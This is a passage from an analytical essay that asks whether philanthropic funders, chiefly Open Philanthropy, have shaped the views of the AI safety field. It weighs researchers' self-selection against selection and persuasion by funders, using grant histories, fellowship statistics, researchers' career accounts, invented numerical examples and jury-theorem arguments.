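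AI safety also has something like the funder that rewards merit. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that fellows who wanted to continue needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and independent funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. Fellows could strengthen their applications with work they had done on a fellowship that Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for. A new donor who backed the applicants with the best records would give these fellows a further advantage. To avoid this, the donor would have to judge applicants' achievements relative to the support they had received, which is harder in AI safety than in cardiology because so many applicants have had some philanthropic support.

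### A sponsor with nothing to sell

The most obvious difference between Coefficient Giving and the drug companies is that it doesn't sell a product that safety research could threaten. This matters less than one might expect, because Holman and Bruner's model includes only the sponsor's rule about whom to fund, not its motives. A charity that sincerely believed in treatment B and kept funding people whose methods favoured it would do as much harm as a drug company that did the same.

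In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin simulated a central funding body and found that the way it allocated money affected how widely researchers explored. When the range of possible projects was large, schemes with an explicit random element did much better than peer review. A funder could therefore narrow a field simply by trusting expert judgement. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* adds that choosing at random loses some of the efficiency funders gain by learning from past results.

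A philanthropy can, however, change its rule for choosing whom to fund. The drug companies lost interest in Winkle when he brought them bad news, whereas a funder that wanted to know the truth might have doubled his grant. This is a reason to expect philanthropic selection to do less damage. But the funder has to recognise its mistake first. Even if it wants to be corrected, it may hear too little disagreement, because many of the experts it would consult are people it has helped to establish.

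The contrast with industry is also weaker for prospective donors from Anthropic. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that shared advisers, sources of information and financial interests could push their giving in a similar direction, although it concedes that some may fund the company's critics.

Holman and Bruner also assumed that the sponsor was wrong. If it had favoured treatment A instead, the same process would have tended to move the community towards the truth. Their model therefore gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on AI safety researchers' agreement about the dangers of AI, but no reason to think the researchers are mistaken. Agreement among 20 experts is weaker evidence if a funder helped to choose them partly for their outlook.

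### Few trials to settle the question

Cardiologists eventually discovered their mistake by counting deaths, but nobody can run repeated trials of whether humanity survives much more capable AI. A sponsor therefore has no stream of results to multiply on the central question, and this part of Holman and Bruner's model doesn't carry over well.

Their mechanism could still apply to narrower, testable questions, such as whether a monitoring method catches a model that misbehaves in a staged exercise. The exercise is a surrogate for the model's behavior in real use, much as a steadier heartbeat was a surrogate for survival. If funders preferred quick exercises to slower, more realistic studies, quick exercises could become standard even if they were misleading.

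A shortage of decisive tests also makes mistakes harder to correct. When data can't settle a question, people rely more on arguments and on what their colleagues think, so it matters more who those colleagues are. Transformer describes a field where young researchers can get training, find funding and publish their work without leaving the AI safety community. Outsiders therefore have fewer chances to notice a shared error.

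A sponsor can also affect which questions a field studies without biasing any of the answers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The tobacco industry supported him because his findings drew attention to causes of cancer other than smoking. This kind of selection fits AI safety better than the kind involving biased trials, because any funder with a limited budget has to choose among topics. Even if every funded paper on catastrophic risk were correct, the field might know less about some other harm than it would have under a different funder.

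### Whether it has happened

Models like these show how something could happen, which Weatherall and colleagues call "how-possibly" information. They are more confident that such tactics worked for the tobacco industry because historians have documented them in detail. Nobody has compiled a comparable history of AI safety funding.

Showing that something is possible is enough to refute some claims. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* uses Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the belief that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. The model is also a counterexample to the inference that a funder can't have influenced a field if everyone in it formed their views independently. Establishing whether a funder has actually influenced a field requires evidence about real people and grants.

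Research on social media offers an example of how to investigate industrial selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) argues that technology companies can benefit from it because funding leads to publications, promotion and prestige. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West et al., 2026) looked for ties between four technology companies and the 1,210 researchers who wrote 295 papers in leading journals. It counted the years in which each researcher had received funding from a company or collaborated with it, and found that 10% of the researchers accounted for 79% of the total.

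That concentration is less striking given that only 21% of authors had any tie that journal rules would require them to disclose. If those authors had shared the total equally, 10% of all authors would still have accounted for nearly half of it. Other findings are closer to what industrial selection would produce. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had ties, and 34% of the academic editors did. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on platform dynamics.

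But the companies may have sought out researchers who were already prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively show that industry money redirected the research.

A similar study of AI safety would need to record what researchers believed before their first grant, how much support they later received and how many newcomers they trained. If industrial selection is at work, researchers whose early views matched the funder's should have trained more people than equally able colleagues whose views didn't. The study would also have to follow rejected applicants, as would a study of the fellowships.

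## Replies: evidence that conviction came before the money

The central ideas of AI safety are older than Open Philanthropy's interest in them. This is a good argument for the self-selection defence, because a view that somebody held in 2007 can't have come from a grant made in 2015.

The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, opened at Oxford in 2005. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was promoting Yudkowsky's ideas by 2007. That year, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of.

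| Year | Ideas | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens | |
| 2007 | Karnofsky first hears the case for worrying about AI | |
| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes a long criticism of the Singularity Institute | GiveWell declines to recommend the institute to donors |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Karnofsky's team begins a brief investigation of AI risk |
| 2015 | Researchers attend a conference on AI risk, and an open letter follows | Elon Musk gives $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy funds the same institute's call for proposals |
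| 2016 | | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority and seeks to fund the growth of effective altruism |
| 2017 | | Open Philanthropy gives about $43 million for technical safety, $30 million of it to OpenAI |

So the field's founding convictions came before Open Philanthropy's money, but not before all philanthropic money. Earlier donors helped to keep those convictions in circulation. According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year around 2015. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund now distributes, was one of MIRI's major donors.

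For individual researchers, we can compare when they first heard the ideas with when the money arrived. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the median respondent first came across effective altruism or related ideas in 2015. Karnofsky didn't announce an interest in funding that community's growth until 2016, so about half the respondents had heard of the ideas before Open Philanthropy's grants could have done much to spread them. Rose acknowledges that the survey tended to miss people who had been around for longer, so the share was probably higher among established researchers at the time.

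This is good evidence about people who entered before 2020, but most people now in the field entered later. It is also evidence about first contact, which can come years before conviction. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he discovered LessWrong at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. At university he still considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. 80,000 Hours then convinced him on a call that he could explore the field without being certain, and put him in touch with people who worked in it.

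Bergal published nine such accounts, which aren't a representative sample. Only two clearly describe a concern about AI from before the person joined any group. Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but didn't expect it in his lifetime. Both credit people they met at Harvard with turning the concern into something they might work on. In other accounts the conviction came later. Kidd, the director of MATS, had read LessWrong in high school, but *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, persuaded him to work on AI while he was helping to run a student group. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, became convinced at a workshop in 2022.

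### Who paid for the books

Some readers got the founding texts, or later books that make a similar case, at a funder's expense. Open Philanthropy gave $24,745 to buy effective altruism books and distribute them at Harvard and MIT with the help of student groups. According to its grant record, it also offered a Stanford conference up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice*. It gave $240,000 to an essay contest about the same book, to cover prizes, reviewers and copies to post to contestants, and $80,500 to another contest on William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

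Open Philanthropy also paid for publicity. It gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $38,350 to promote *The Precipice*, and said it hoped to inform people inside and outside the movement. A $60,859 contract helped Brian Christian promote *The Alignment Problem*, which Open Philanthropy hoped would interest academics in the subject.

These six grants, including the prizes, total less than $500,000, a small sum beside the $150 million Bergal's team gave away in 2025. A book can still matter a lot to its reader. Wu received a copy of *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard, and he now works on alignment at OpenAI. He doesn't mention who paid for the copy. Hobbhahn got his copy of *Superintelligence* in 2015, probably too early for Open Philanthropy to have been involved. Many free books must also go unread, and some keen students would have bought their own.

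The ideas are older than the funding, so they did not come from funders, and neither did the convictions of many early entrants. This matters much less for people who entered recently, because funders can affect who encounters an idea they did not originate, just as societies that give away Bibles affect who reads a book much older than they are.

### How the community persuaded its funder

The community also changed the mind of Karnofsky, who went on to fund it. He described the change in detail in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He recalled that he found AI risk fascinating when he first heard of it but felt unqualified to judge it. The Singularity Institute's lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise struck him most, and he assumed that experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to state.

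Karnofsky never dismissed the subject itself. In a post by GiveWell (2010), he said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he didn't think donating to the institute would do much good. The following year Tallinn argued the institute's side in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), but Karnofsky remained unconvinced. Among other things, Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

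GiveWell's followers kept asking about the institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend it. He imagined that the institute had built a vastly intelligent AI, had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

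His other main objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes and displays the best one, but the user decides what to do. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that very capable AI could also work as a tool, which would be much safer, and that the institute might be increasing the danger by concentrating on agents. He suggested that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it.

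By early 2015 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risk. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and got the impression that their colleagues had little interest in the subject or feared looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete objections. He had skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication, found its message very similar to the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, so he was surprised when it attracted a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem in aligning AI with human values. None of the criticisms Karnofsky saw from AI researchers relied on anything like his distinction between tools and agents. The 2015 conference confirmed his impression that there were none of the strong objections he had assumed must exist.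 He had also learned more about deep learning, which made the transparent tools he had in mind seem harder to build.

In a shorter version on Open Philanthropy's blog, Karnofsky admitted that he had once regarded AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists. The Singularity Institute's staff held their views for years while he was publicly advising donors against supporting the institute. This history is very hard to reconcile with the idea that a philanthropist brought his own opinion to the field and paid people to adopt it.

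Critics can accept this account and still point out that the funder and the researchers got their views from a common source. Suppose a teacher convinces a student of a theory and later convinces the chair of a scholarship committee, who gives the student an award. The committee didn't convince the student, but the chair's agreement adds little evidence for the theory, because the same teacher convinced them both.

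Karnofsky's agreement deserves somewhat more weight than the chair's, since he began as a public critic and explained what changed his mind. But some of what changed it came from the community and its earlier donors. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2015 conference. Karnofsky also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute and by then at Open Philanthropy. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. There may also have been selection among donors. If a community puts its case to many rich people, those who find it convincing become its funders, and the rest get little attention.

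Karnofsky's change of mind also affected how he chose what to fund. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or some of MIRI's staff. He decided to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant effective altruists, and less to a lack of support from recognised experts. He also came to believe one of the best things a philanthropist can do is help communities grow if they "deeply share the philanthropist's values and goals". He thought effective altruism was the most likely place to find such people, so Open Philanthropy put Beckstead in charge of grants to help it grow.

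That is close to the funder endorsing premise 4, at least about values, though Karnofsky added that he valued critics who rejected the whole aim of doing as much good as possible. But from 2016 the influence ran both ways. The community had helped form the funder's views, and the funder was now paying for the community to grow while treating the community's interest in an idea as a reason to take it seriously.

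Funding soon grew far beyond what the community had previously had. Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on AI in 2016 than on its other causes, though not necessarily by spending more money. By one count, its grants for technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016, before jumping to $43 million. The history up to 2015 shows that Open Philanthropy did not originate the ideas, but it has no bearing on which of the many people who might have worked on them later got the money and training to do so.

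### More applicants than places

MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of its applicants for summer 2026. A defender of the programmes can reasonably say that they aren't pressuring anyone to join, since far more people want to work on AI safety than the programmes can take. Funders may be meeting a demand that they didn't create.

However, when a programme has many more applicants than places, its choice among them matters more. If it admitted everybody, its participants would hold the same mix of views as its applicants. MATS is selective enough that it could in principle fill every place with people who hold an opinion shared by only 6% of applicants, provided enough of them were good at the work. In practice it moderately favours applicants who agree with it about the risks from AI, and it can do so only because it rejects most applicants.

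The number of applications is also a poor guide to how many people were already convinced. One person may apply to several programmes, and a paid research position with a well-known mentor will attract some applicants who mainly want the position, especially if other machine learning jobs are hard to get.

Funders' case for this spending depends partly on their ability to create demand. Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety may almost double a person's lifetime impact. This argument works only if such persuasion is feasible, and Bergal thinks it is because the surveys and her conversations suggest that fairly simple efforts reliably change people's careers. A guide on the EA Forum similarly attributes some of the field's growth to public interest but much of it to active recruitment and training.

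Both sources were written to interest readers in field-building, so they may exaggerate what it achieves. But defenders of the field can't consistently credit its programmes with the growth when they ask for money and then say the programmes played no part in it when critics mention influence. If a programme has recruited people who would otherwise have done something else, it created part of the demand.

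Some of the demand may also come from social pressure. One reader of Bergal's post claimed to have met dozens of people with experience in other worthwhile work who seemed to feel pressured to move into AI, whatever their skills or interests. A reply said Kairos had tried to word its decision emails to encourage applicants better suited to other work to consider it, without discouraging those who might take a rejection too seriously. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest programmes affect who keeps trying as well as who gets in.

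The number of applicants counts against the version of the objection in which funding converts sceptics. A fellowship with nearly 20 applicants for every offer can fill its places without converting anyone, so if it changes the field's opinions, it probably does so by choosing among applicants, which would be a composition effect.

### Newcomers since ChatGPT

Someone who entered AI safety in 2018 may well have spent time among effective altruists first, while a newcomer in 2026 has probably used AI for years and read about its dangers in an ordinary newspaper. This fits Bergal's impression that newcomers now more often come to AI safety directly than through effective altruism.

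Bergal gives no figures for this change, and it doesn't quite support the self-selection defence, because she is comparing entry through effective altruism with entry through AI safety itself. A student who joins an AI safety group in her first week at university and then takes a BlueDot course has entered through AI safety itself, but Coefficient may have paid for both the group and the course.

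Even the public debate includes some funded material. Bergal's list of recent popular works on AI risk includes the scenario *AI 2027*, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the video series *AI in Context*. 80,000 Hours produces the series and hired Floyd to present it. Someone who first learned about AI risk from one of its videos might truthfully say that she found the subject online by herself. Bergal wants more writing and video like this, particularly if it reaches new audiences.

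People can also enter AI safety in more ways that don't depend on philanthropy. Besides jobs at AI companies and in government, a programmer can now apply to a safety start-up. By one count, investors have put about $268 million into such companies, and founders started a record 24 organisations in the field in 2024. The count doesn't cover how the founders and their first employees became interested in safety. Some may have come through a fellowship, as Hobbhahn did before he founded Apollo.

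Researchers could test this reply fairly cheaply by surveying new staff at safety organisations. They would ask where staff first heard the case for AI risk and what they did next, then look up who had paid for each step. They could also compare the opinions of people who had and hadn't used funded routes. If the two groups held much the same mix of views, the routes would probably have little effect on the field's opinions, however many people used them. If people from outside the routes disagreed with one another much more, that would mean either that the routes narrow opinion or that people with similar views prefer to use them.

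### Senior researchers from outside

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had long been eminent in their field when they became prominent public voices on the dangers of AI in 2023. They didn't need a student group or a fellowship to introduce them to the subject. Their example is enough to refute the claim that only funded recruitment could produce such concern.

This evidence doesn't show what share of the field would have become concerned in the same way. Opinion is also divided among researchers as eminent as Hinton and Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Three people are too few to generalize from, but they disagree about this risk more than AI safety researchers generally do.

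Russell's history is more useful for judging funder influence, because he later received Open Philanthropy's money. Karnofsky's team interviewed him in February 2014, and he expressed concern about aligning AI with human values in the debate over *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy first supported his new Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, with about $5.6 million, and again in 2019. It also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to help promote his book *Human Compatible*, according to Open Philanthropy. He wasn't a complete outsider, since he sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded, but his opinion clearly didn't come from the grants.

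They did help him spread it and train others, much as the sponsor's money does in Holman and Bruner's model. Nanda, for example, interned at Russell's centre before joining Anthropic.

Senior researchers' endorsements can also be hard to interpret. Many well-known scientists signed the open letter that followed the 2015 conference, but its wording was broad, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how many signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI. It saw such support as a reason to take the problem more seriously. It also thought that signing without comment, if signatories didn't mean to support this research, suggested a lack of engagement, and that this was a reason to err on the side of concern because the people best placed to examine the risk might not be doing so. The second inference may well be correct, but a funder who reasons this way will treat both support and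 indifference from experts as reasons to continue, and only a detailed rebuttal is likely to change its mind.

### Grants to people who disagree

A funder that wanted only agreement would have had little reason to support Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson is sceptical of a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable than people. His reasons, which he discussed with Open Philanthropy's staff in April 2016, include how complex systems typically improve and how much advantage an innovation tends to give. Open Philanthropy summarised the conversation in *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016).

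Two months later Open Philanthropy awarded Hanson a three-year grant, which eventually came to $277,435. The grant was to study a future in which people build advanced AI by steadily accumulating software, and no single company or state controls it. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* explains that the funder didn't necessarily consider this the most likely future and disagreed with some claims in his previous book. The funder supported him partly because it thought he was a particularly original thinker.

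Open Philanthropy also believed that Hanson would turn to other research without the grant, and it was fairly confident that nobody else planned to pay for the work. If it was right, the dissenting project existed because of the grant. That is good evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated dissent, but it is also funder influence as defined earlier, since research on AI would have been narrower without the grant.

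The funder also invited disagreement more generally through other grants. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might influence its views on how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Coefficient has also funded Transformer's criticism of the field and the Curve, a conference that brings together people from different camps in the AI debate.

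These examples refute the claim that the funder pays only people who agree with it, but the sums are modest. Hanson's grant, for three years' work, was about 4% of what Open Philanthropy gave for technical safety in 2016 alone. The share of all grants that goes to dissenters would be hard to calculate, because grant records usually describe the work, not the recipient's opinions. For instance, Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a research organisation, about $2.6 million over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability and hire others to help. To classify that grant, a researcher would have to find out separately what Belrose and perhaps her assistants think about catastrophic risk.

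A researcher would also need to decide how much disagreement should count. Hanson and Open Philanthropy disagreed about how AI might develop, but the funder liked his interest in scenarios where AI transforms the world. Somebody who considers those scenarios a distraction from the harm AI does today disagrees with the funder far more deeply. How much such critics receive to train newcomers would be especially informative, because a fellowship could add several dissenters to the field every year, whereas a book grant supports one for a few years.

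## Where self-selection ends and funder influence begins

Self-selection and funder influence can both affect the same researcher, so we can't separate the two by sorting researchers into groups. In theory, though, we can distinguish their effects on the field's mix of views.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people are interested in working on AI safety. Of these, 300 worry that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the other 700 are interested for different reasons. Without funding, 20% of the worried people and 5% of the rest enter the field. That gives 60 worried entrants and 35 others, so 63% of the field is worried, compared with 30% of the people who were interested. Self-selection accounts for all of this difference.

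A philanthropy then starts paying for fellowships, and the result depends on whom they help.

| What the funding does | Worried | Others | Worried share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no funding) | 60 | 35 | 63% |
| Doubles both groups' rates of entry | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| Doubles only the worried group's rate | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| Doubles only the worried group's rate, then persuades 10 of the others | 130 | 25 | 84% |

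Doubling both rates doubles the size of the field but leaves the worried share at 63%, which is a scale effect. Doubling only the worried group's rate raises the share to 77%, which is a composition effect, although the field also grows from 95 people to 155. If the programmes then persuade ten of the 35 others, the share rises to 84%, which is a persuasion effect.

If interviewed, all 120 worried entrants could truthfully say that they were worried before they heard of the fellowships, yet half of them would not have entered without the money. The 60 worried people in the unfunded field would have given the same answer. To detect the composition effect, an interviewer would need to know the views of the people who never got in.

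Philanthropy can also change the mix without adding anyone to the field. Suppose there are only 95 jobs, and the 155 candidates compete for them on equal terms. The worried candidates would get 73 or 74 of the jobs, compared with 60 before the funding, and their share would still be 77%.

It isn't obvious what an even-handed funder would do. Doubling both groups' entry rates seems fair and would keep the worried share at 63%. Fellowships could instead raise everybody's chance of entering by 20 percentage points, roughly as a lottery open to all 1,000 people might. Then 40% of the worried and 25% of the rest would enter, or 120 and 175 people, and the worried share would fall to 41%. So a funder that ignored applicants' opinions entirely could make the field less worried than self-selection alone would have. People who agreed on all these figures could still disagree about whether a funder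 that left the share at 63% had favoured the worried.

### The choice of starting point

The example took the 300 worried people as given. Suppose a philanthropy had earlier paid for videos, free books and talks, and this outreach had raised the number of worried people from 200 to 300. Without the outreach or the fellowships, 20% of the 200 worried people and 5% of the other 800 would have entered the field. That is 40 people from each group, so 50% of the field would have been worried instead of 63%.

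The 63% that seemed to come from self-selection alone therefore came partly from funding. The 100 people the outreach persuaded would still say, correctly, that they were worried before they applied to anything.

Outreach can also work by attracting people instead of changing their minds. If the extra 100 were already worried but had never considered a career in AI safety, then without the outreach there would have been 900 interested people, 200 of them worried. The field would have had 40 worried entrants and 35 others, or 53% worried. We would need to know whether the outreach changed people's minds or attracted people who were already worried to choose between 50% and 53%, and that is hard to find out years later.

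The size of the funder's influence depends on which alternative we compare with the final result of 84%.

| Alternative | Worried share | Difference from 84% |
|---|---|---|
| The same interested people, but no fellowships | 63% | 21 points |
| No outreach and no fellowships | 50% | 34 points |
| The same outreach, but fellowships that double only the other group's rate of entry | 46% | 38 points |

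Each comparison suits a different question. To find out whether a fellowship tilts the field, the person running it should start with the people who were already interested, which gives 21 points. To find out what philanthropy has done to the field since the beginning, a researcher should remove the outreach as well, which gives 34. The 38 points measure the funder's power, meaning how much difference it could have made by backing other people. Anyone who quotes one of these figures, or draws a line between self-selection and funder influence, has to state the starting point.

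The 34 points don't divide neatly among the funder's activities either. If we count the outreach first, it raises the worried share from 50% to just over 63%, a gain of 13 points. If we count it after the fellowships have doubled the worried group's rate of entry, it raises the share from 66.7% to 77.4%, a gain of less than 11. Because the two activities' effects on the mix overlap, any share of the credit we give the outreach depends on which activity we count first.

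We also have to specify whose money we are removing when we choose a starting point. Tallinn and other donors were supporting organisations that spread these ideas before Open Philanthropy took an interest. If another donor would have paid for the outreach, removing one funder takes us back only to 63%, while removing all philanthropy takes us back to 50%. People who discuss "the funder" may mean a single funder or all philanthropy.

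Defenders of the field tend to begin the story when somebody applies to a programme, and by then the applicant is usually already worried. That is too late to test whether self-selection is independent of funders, because the claim is partly about where the worried applicants came from. Starting earlier would be a better test, but it requires a number that nobody has, the real equivalent of the 200. We can't even be sure that removing the early outreach would lower the worried share. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal concedes that such work can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, although she thinks the benefits have probably been much larger than the harms.

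### Three people's routes into the field

We distinguished four senses of "independent" earlier. A person's entry into the field is independent in the first sense if no funder money appears in her path, and in the second if she would have entered without the funder. The field's mix of views is independent in the third sense if it would have been the same without the funder, and in the fourth if the funder could not have changed it by choosing differently. We can apply these senses to the careers in Bergal's post.

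The life stories are not neutral evidence, because Bergal works for the funder and admits to some cherry-picking. She asked people for their "most important or counterfactual influences", which prompts them to name things that made a difference. Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarised most of them, and Bergal lightly edited the summaries.

Neel Nanda's path into AI safety clearly involved philanthropic money. 80,000 Hours, which advised him, gets most of its income from Coefficient, and Open Philanthropy had funded Russell's centre, where he later interned. It is harder to judge whether he would have entered the field without that money. He had read LessWrong since he was 14, attended a summer programme connected with that community at 17 or 18, and made friends through the effective altruism group at Cambridge. Even so, he nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading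 firm.

The advice call seems to have given Nanda more encouragement than information. He recalls that he already knew some of the people the adviser connected him to, but had lacked the initiative to contact them himself. The pandemic also mattered, since it made a master's degree in 2020 look unappealing and left him with a free year. He spent it on three internships, then took a job at Anthropic, after which he considered it "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in the field. He doesn't say what he would have done without the call. The funded routes together probably made a difference, as did luck.

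His opinions also changed after he had begun. According to 80,000 Hours' account of his career, which appears with an invitation to apply for its free advice, Nanda wanted to reduce the risks from AI but wasn't sure he wanted to spend his career on them. During the internships he became more convinced that the risk was pressing. He was sceptical of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority, and decided that AI safety was a good way to save the lives of people alive today. One could call this persuasion, or say that he revised his view as he learned more about the subject. Either way, early reading doesn't fully explain his conviction, and he didn't adopt every opinion common among the people he met.

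Marius Hobbhahn's history is better evidence of prior conviction. After somebody gave him *Superintelligence* in 2015, he took a computer science degree alongside one in cognitive science, then a master's and a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He had put years of effort into this plan before the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant in 2022, so he would probably have entered the field eventually even without it. Hobbhahn says the grant removed his worries about money and a stable career, so that there was "no excuse anymore", and that he was encouraged that somebody was willing to bet on him.

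Hobbhahn might have entered AI safety without the funder, but his organisation was not independent of it. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Apollo has since hired other people, and some of its staff mentor MATS fellows. The funding may therefore have affected the field most through people Hobbhahn later hired or taught, and an estimate based only on whether he would have entered anyway would miss that effect.

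Julian Hazell gives the clearest answer about his own entry. He says he would probably have entered AI safety without his career grant from Coefficient and his fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, but much more slowly. He was endorsing field-building and works for Coefficient, so he had some reason to exaggerate the grant's effect, which makes his admission that he would probably have entered anyway more credible. By his own estimate, he passes the test of entering without funder money, though he fails the test of having none in his path.

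We can't tell from these three careers whether the field would have had the same mix of views without the funder, because that depends on who would have taken these people's places. Suppose Nanda had gone to Jane Street and Anthropic had hired an equally worried mathematician instead. The money would then have determined who got the job without affecting the mix. One person's memories also can't show whether the funder could have changed the mix by backing other people, because that too is a question about the whole field.

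### When a programme only speeds someone up

A programme that brings Hazell into the field two years early adds two years of work from someone who would have entered anyway. He shouldn't count in full as an entrant whom the funder caused, but he should count in part, because how soon people enter can affect the mix of views while a field is growing.

Suppose the 60 worried people and 35 others in the invented field both grow in number by 50% a year, roughly 80,000 Hours' estimate for the real field. If funding brings only the worried people in six months sooner, there will be about 73 of them when there would otherwise have been 60. Their share rises from 63% to 68%, even though everyone would have joined anyway. The share returns to 63% if growth stops and the others catch up, but by then the people who arrived early may have trained or hired some of those who came later, as in the sponsor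 model.

Getting someone interested in AI safety a few months sooner can also change the course of their career. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient, thinks that friends at Oxford who were already considering AI safety led Brewer to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. That led to a summer fellowship, then one at GovAI, and then an application to Open Philanthropy while Brewer was graduating. Brewer might have caught up without the head start, but a student who becomes interested six months later may miss a fellowship deadline and take another job instead.

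Other people in the post describe the funded routes as closer to necessary. Adam Kaufman imagines that without Harvard's AI safety group he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. He feared superintelligence before he joined, but became convinced that the problem was urgent only afterward, as language models improved. He thinks he probably needed to be around people who planned careers in AI safety to consider one seriously. Gabriel Wu gives much of the credit to students in the same group who noticed him and kept reminding him to apply for things. Their attention could have been a small composition effect if they tended to notice newcomers who already thought as they did, but Wu doesn't say why they picked him.

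Max Nadeau went to Harvard with only a vague idea that he might work on AI. He then discovered that people were already doing so and had "a whole way of thinking about it". If a survey asked him only whether he had been worried beforehand, his answer would show that the conviction came first, but not how much more specific his ideas became afterwards.

Aric Floyd's account suggests that spending can be persuasive in itself. The organisers of a 2022 workshop he attended spent what he called a "kind of absurd" amount per person. He took this as a costly signal that the subject was worth thinking about, and left "pretty bought in". But he also left less convinced that theoretical work on alignment was the right approach.

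### Whether researchers mean what they say

People use the self-selection defence for two purposes, and it works much better for one than the other. The first is to answer the charge that researchers hide their real opinions to get money or avoid losing it. The defence can succeed here even if a funder paid for every route into the field. In the worked example, the fellowships doubled the number of worried entrants, and all 120 were sincere.

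Evidence of sincerity has to come from each person's history. Hobbhahn can point to the degrees he chose before anyone gave him a grant. Others might have old blog posts or have turned down a better-paid job. Researchers who have moved to AI companies can cite views they still hold now that no philanthropy pays them, although they now have an employer to please.

Evidence such as old blog posts clears only the person who produces it. A researcher who privately doubts the danger and keeps quiet will have no such posts, and may appear to agree in a survey. To test whether fear keeps researchers quiet, we would have to find the doubters, perhaps with an anonymous survey or by talking to people who have left.

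### Whether their agreement is independent evidence

People also use the defence to argue that agreement among researchers is good evidence about AI, because if hundreds of people each concluded for themselves that advanced AI is dangerous, they are unlikely all to be wrong. For that argument to hold, it isn't enough that nobody told them what to think.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal dependence, in which people's opinions affect one another, from probabilistic dependence, in which one person's opinion is a clue to another's. In their example, sunny weather makes every juror see more good in the defendant. Even if the jurors never speak to one another, learning that one favours acquittal makes it more likely that the sun is out and that the others favour acquittal too. Their votes are correlated even after accounting for whether the defendant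 is guilty.

The classical jury theorem assumes that no such correlation remains once we know the truth, and that each voter is more likely than not to be right. It concludes that the chance that a majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace these assumptions with more realistic ones. They allow for "hard" problems, on which the available evidence misleads people, so that each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right then approaches the share of problems that are easy. If 70% of problems are easy, even a jury of a million people will be right only about 70% of the time. Whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe could be an easy problem or a hard one, and we can't tell which by counting the people who agree.

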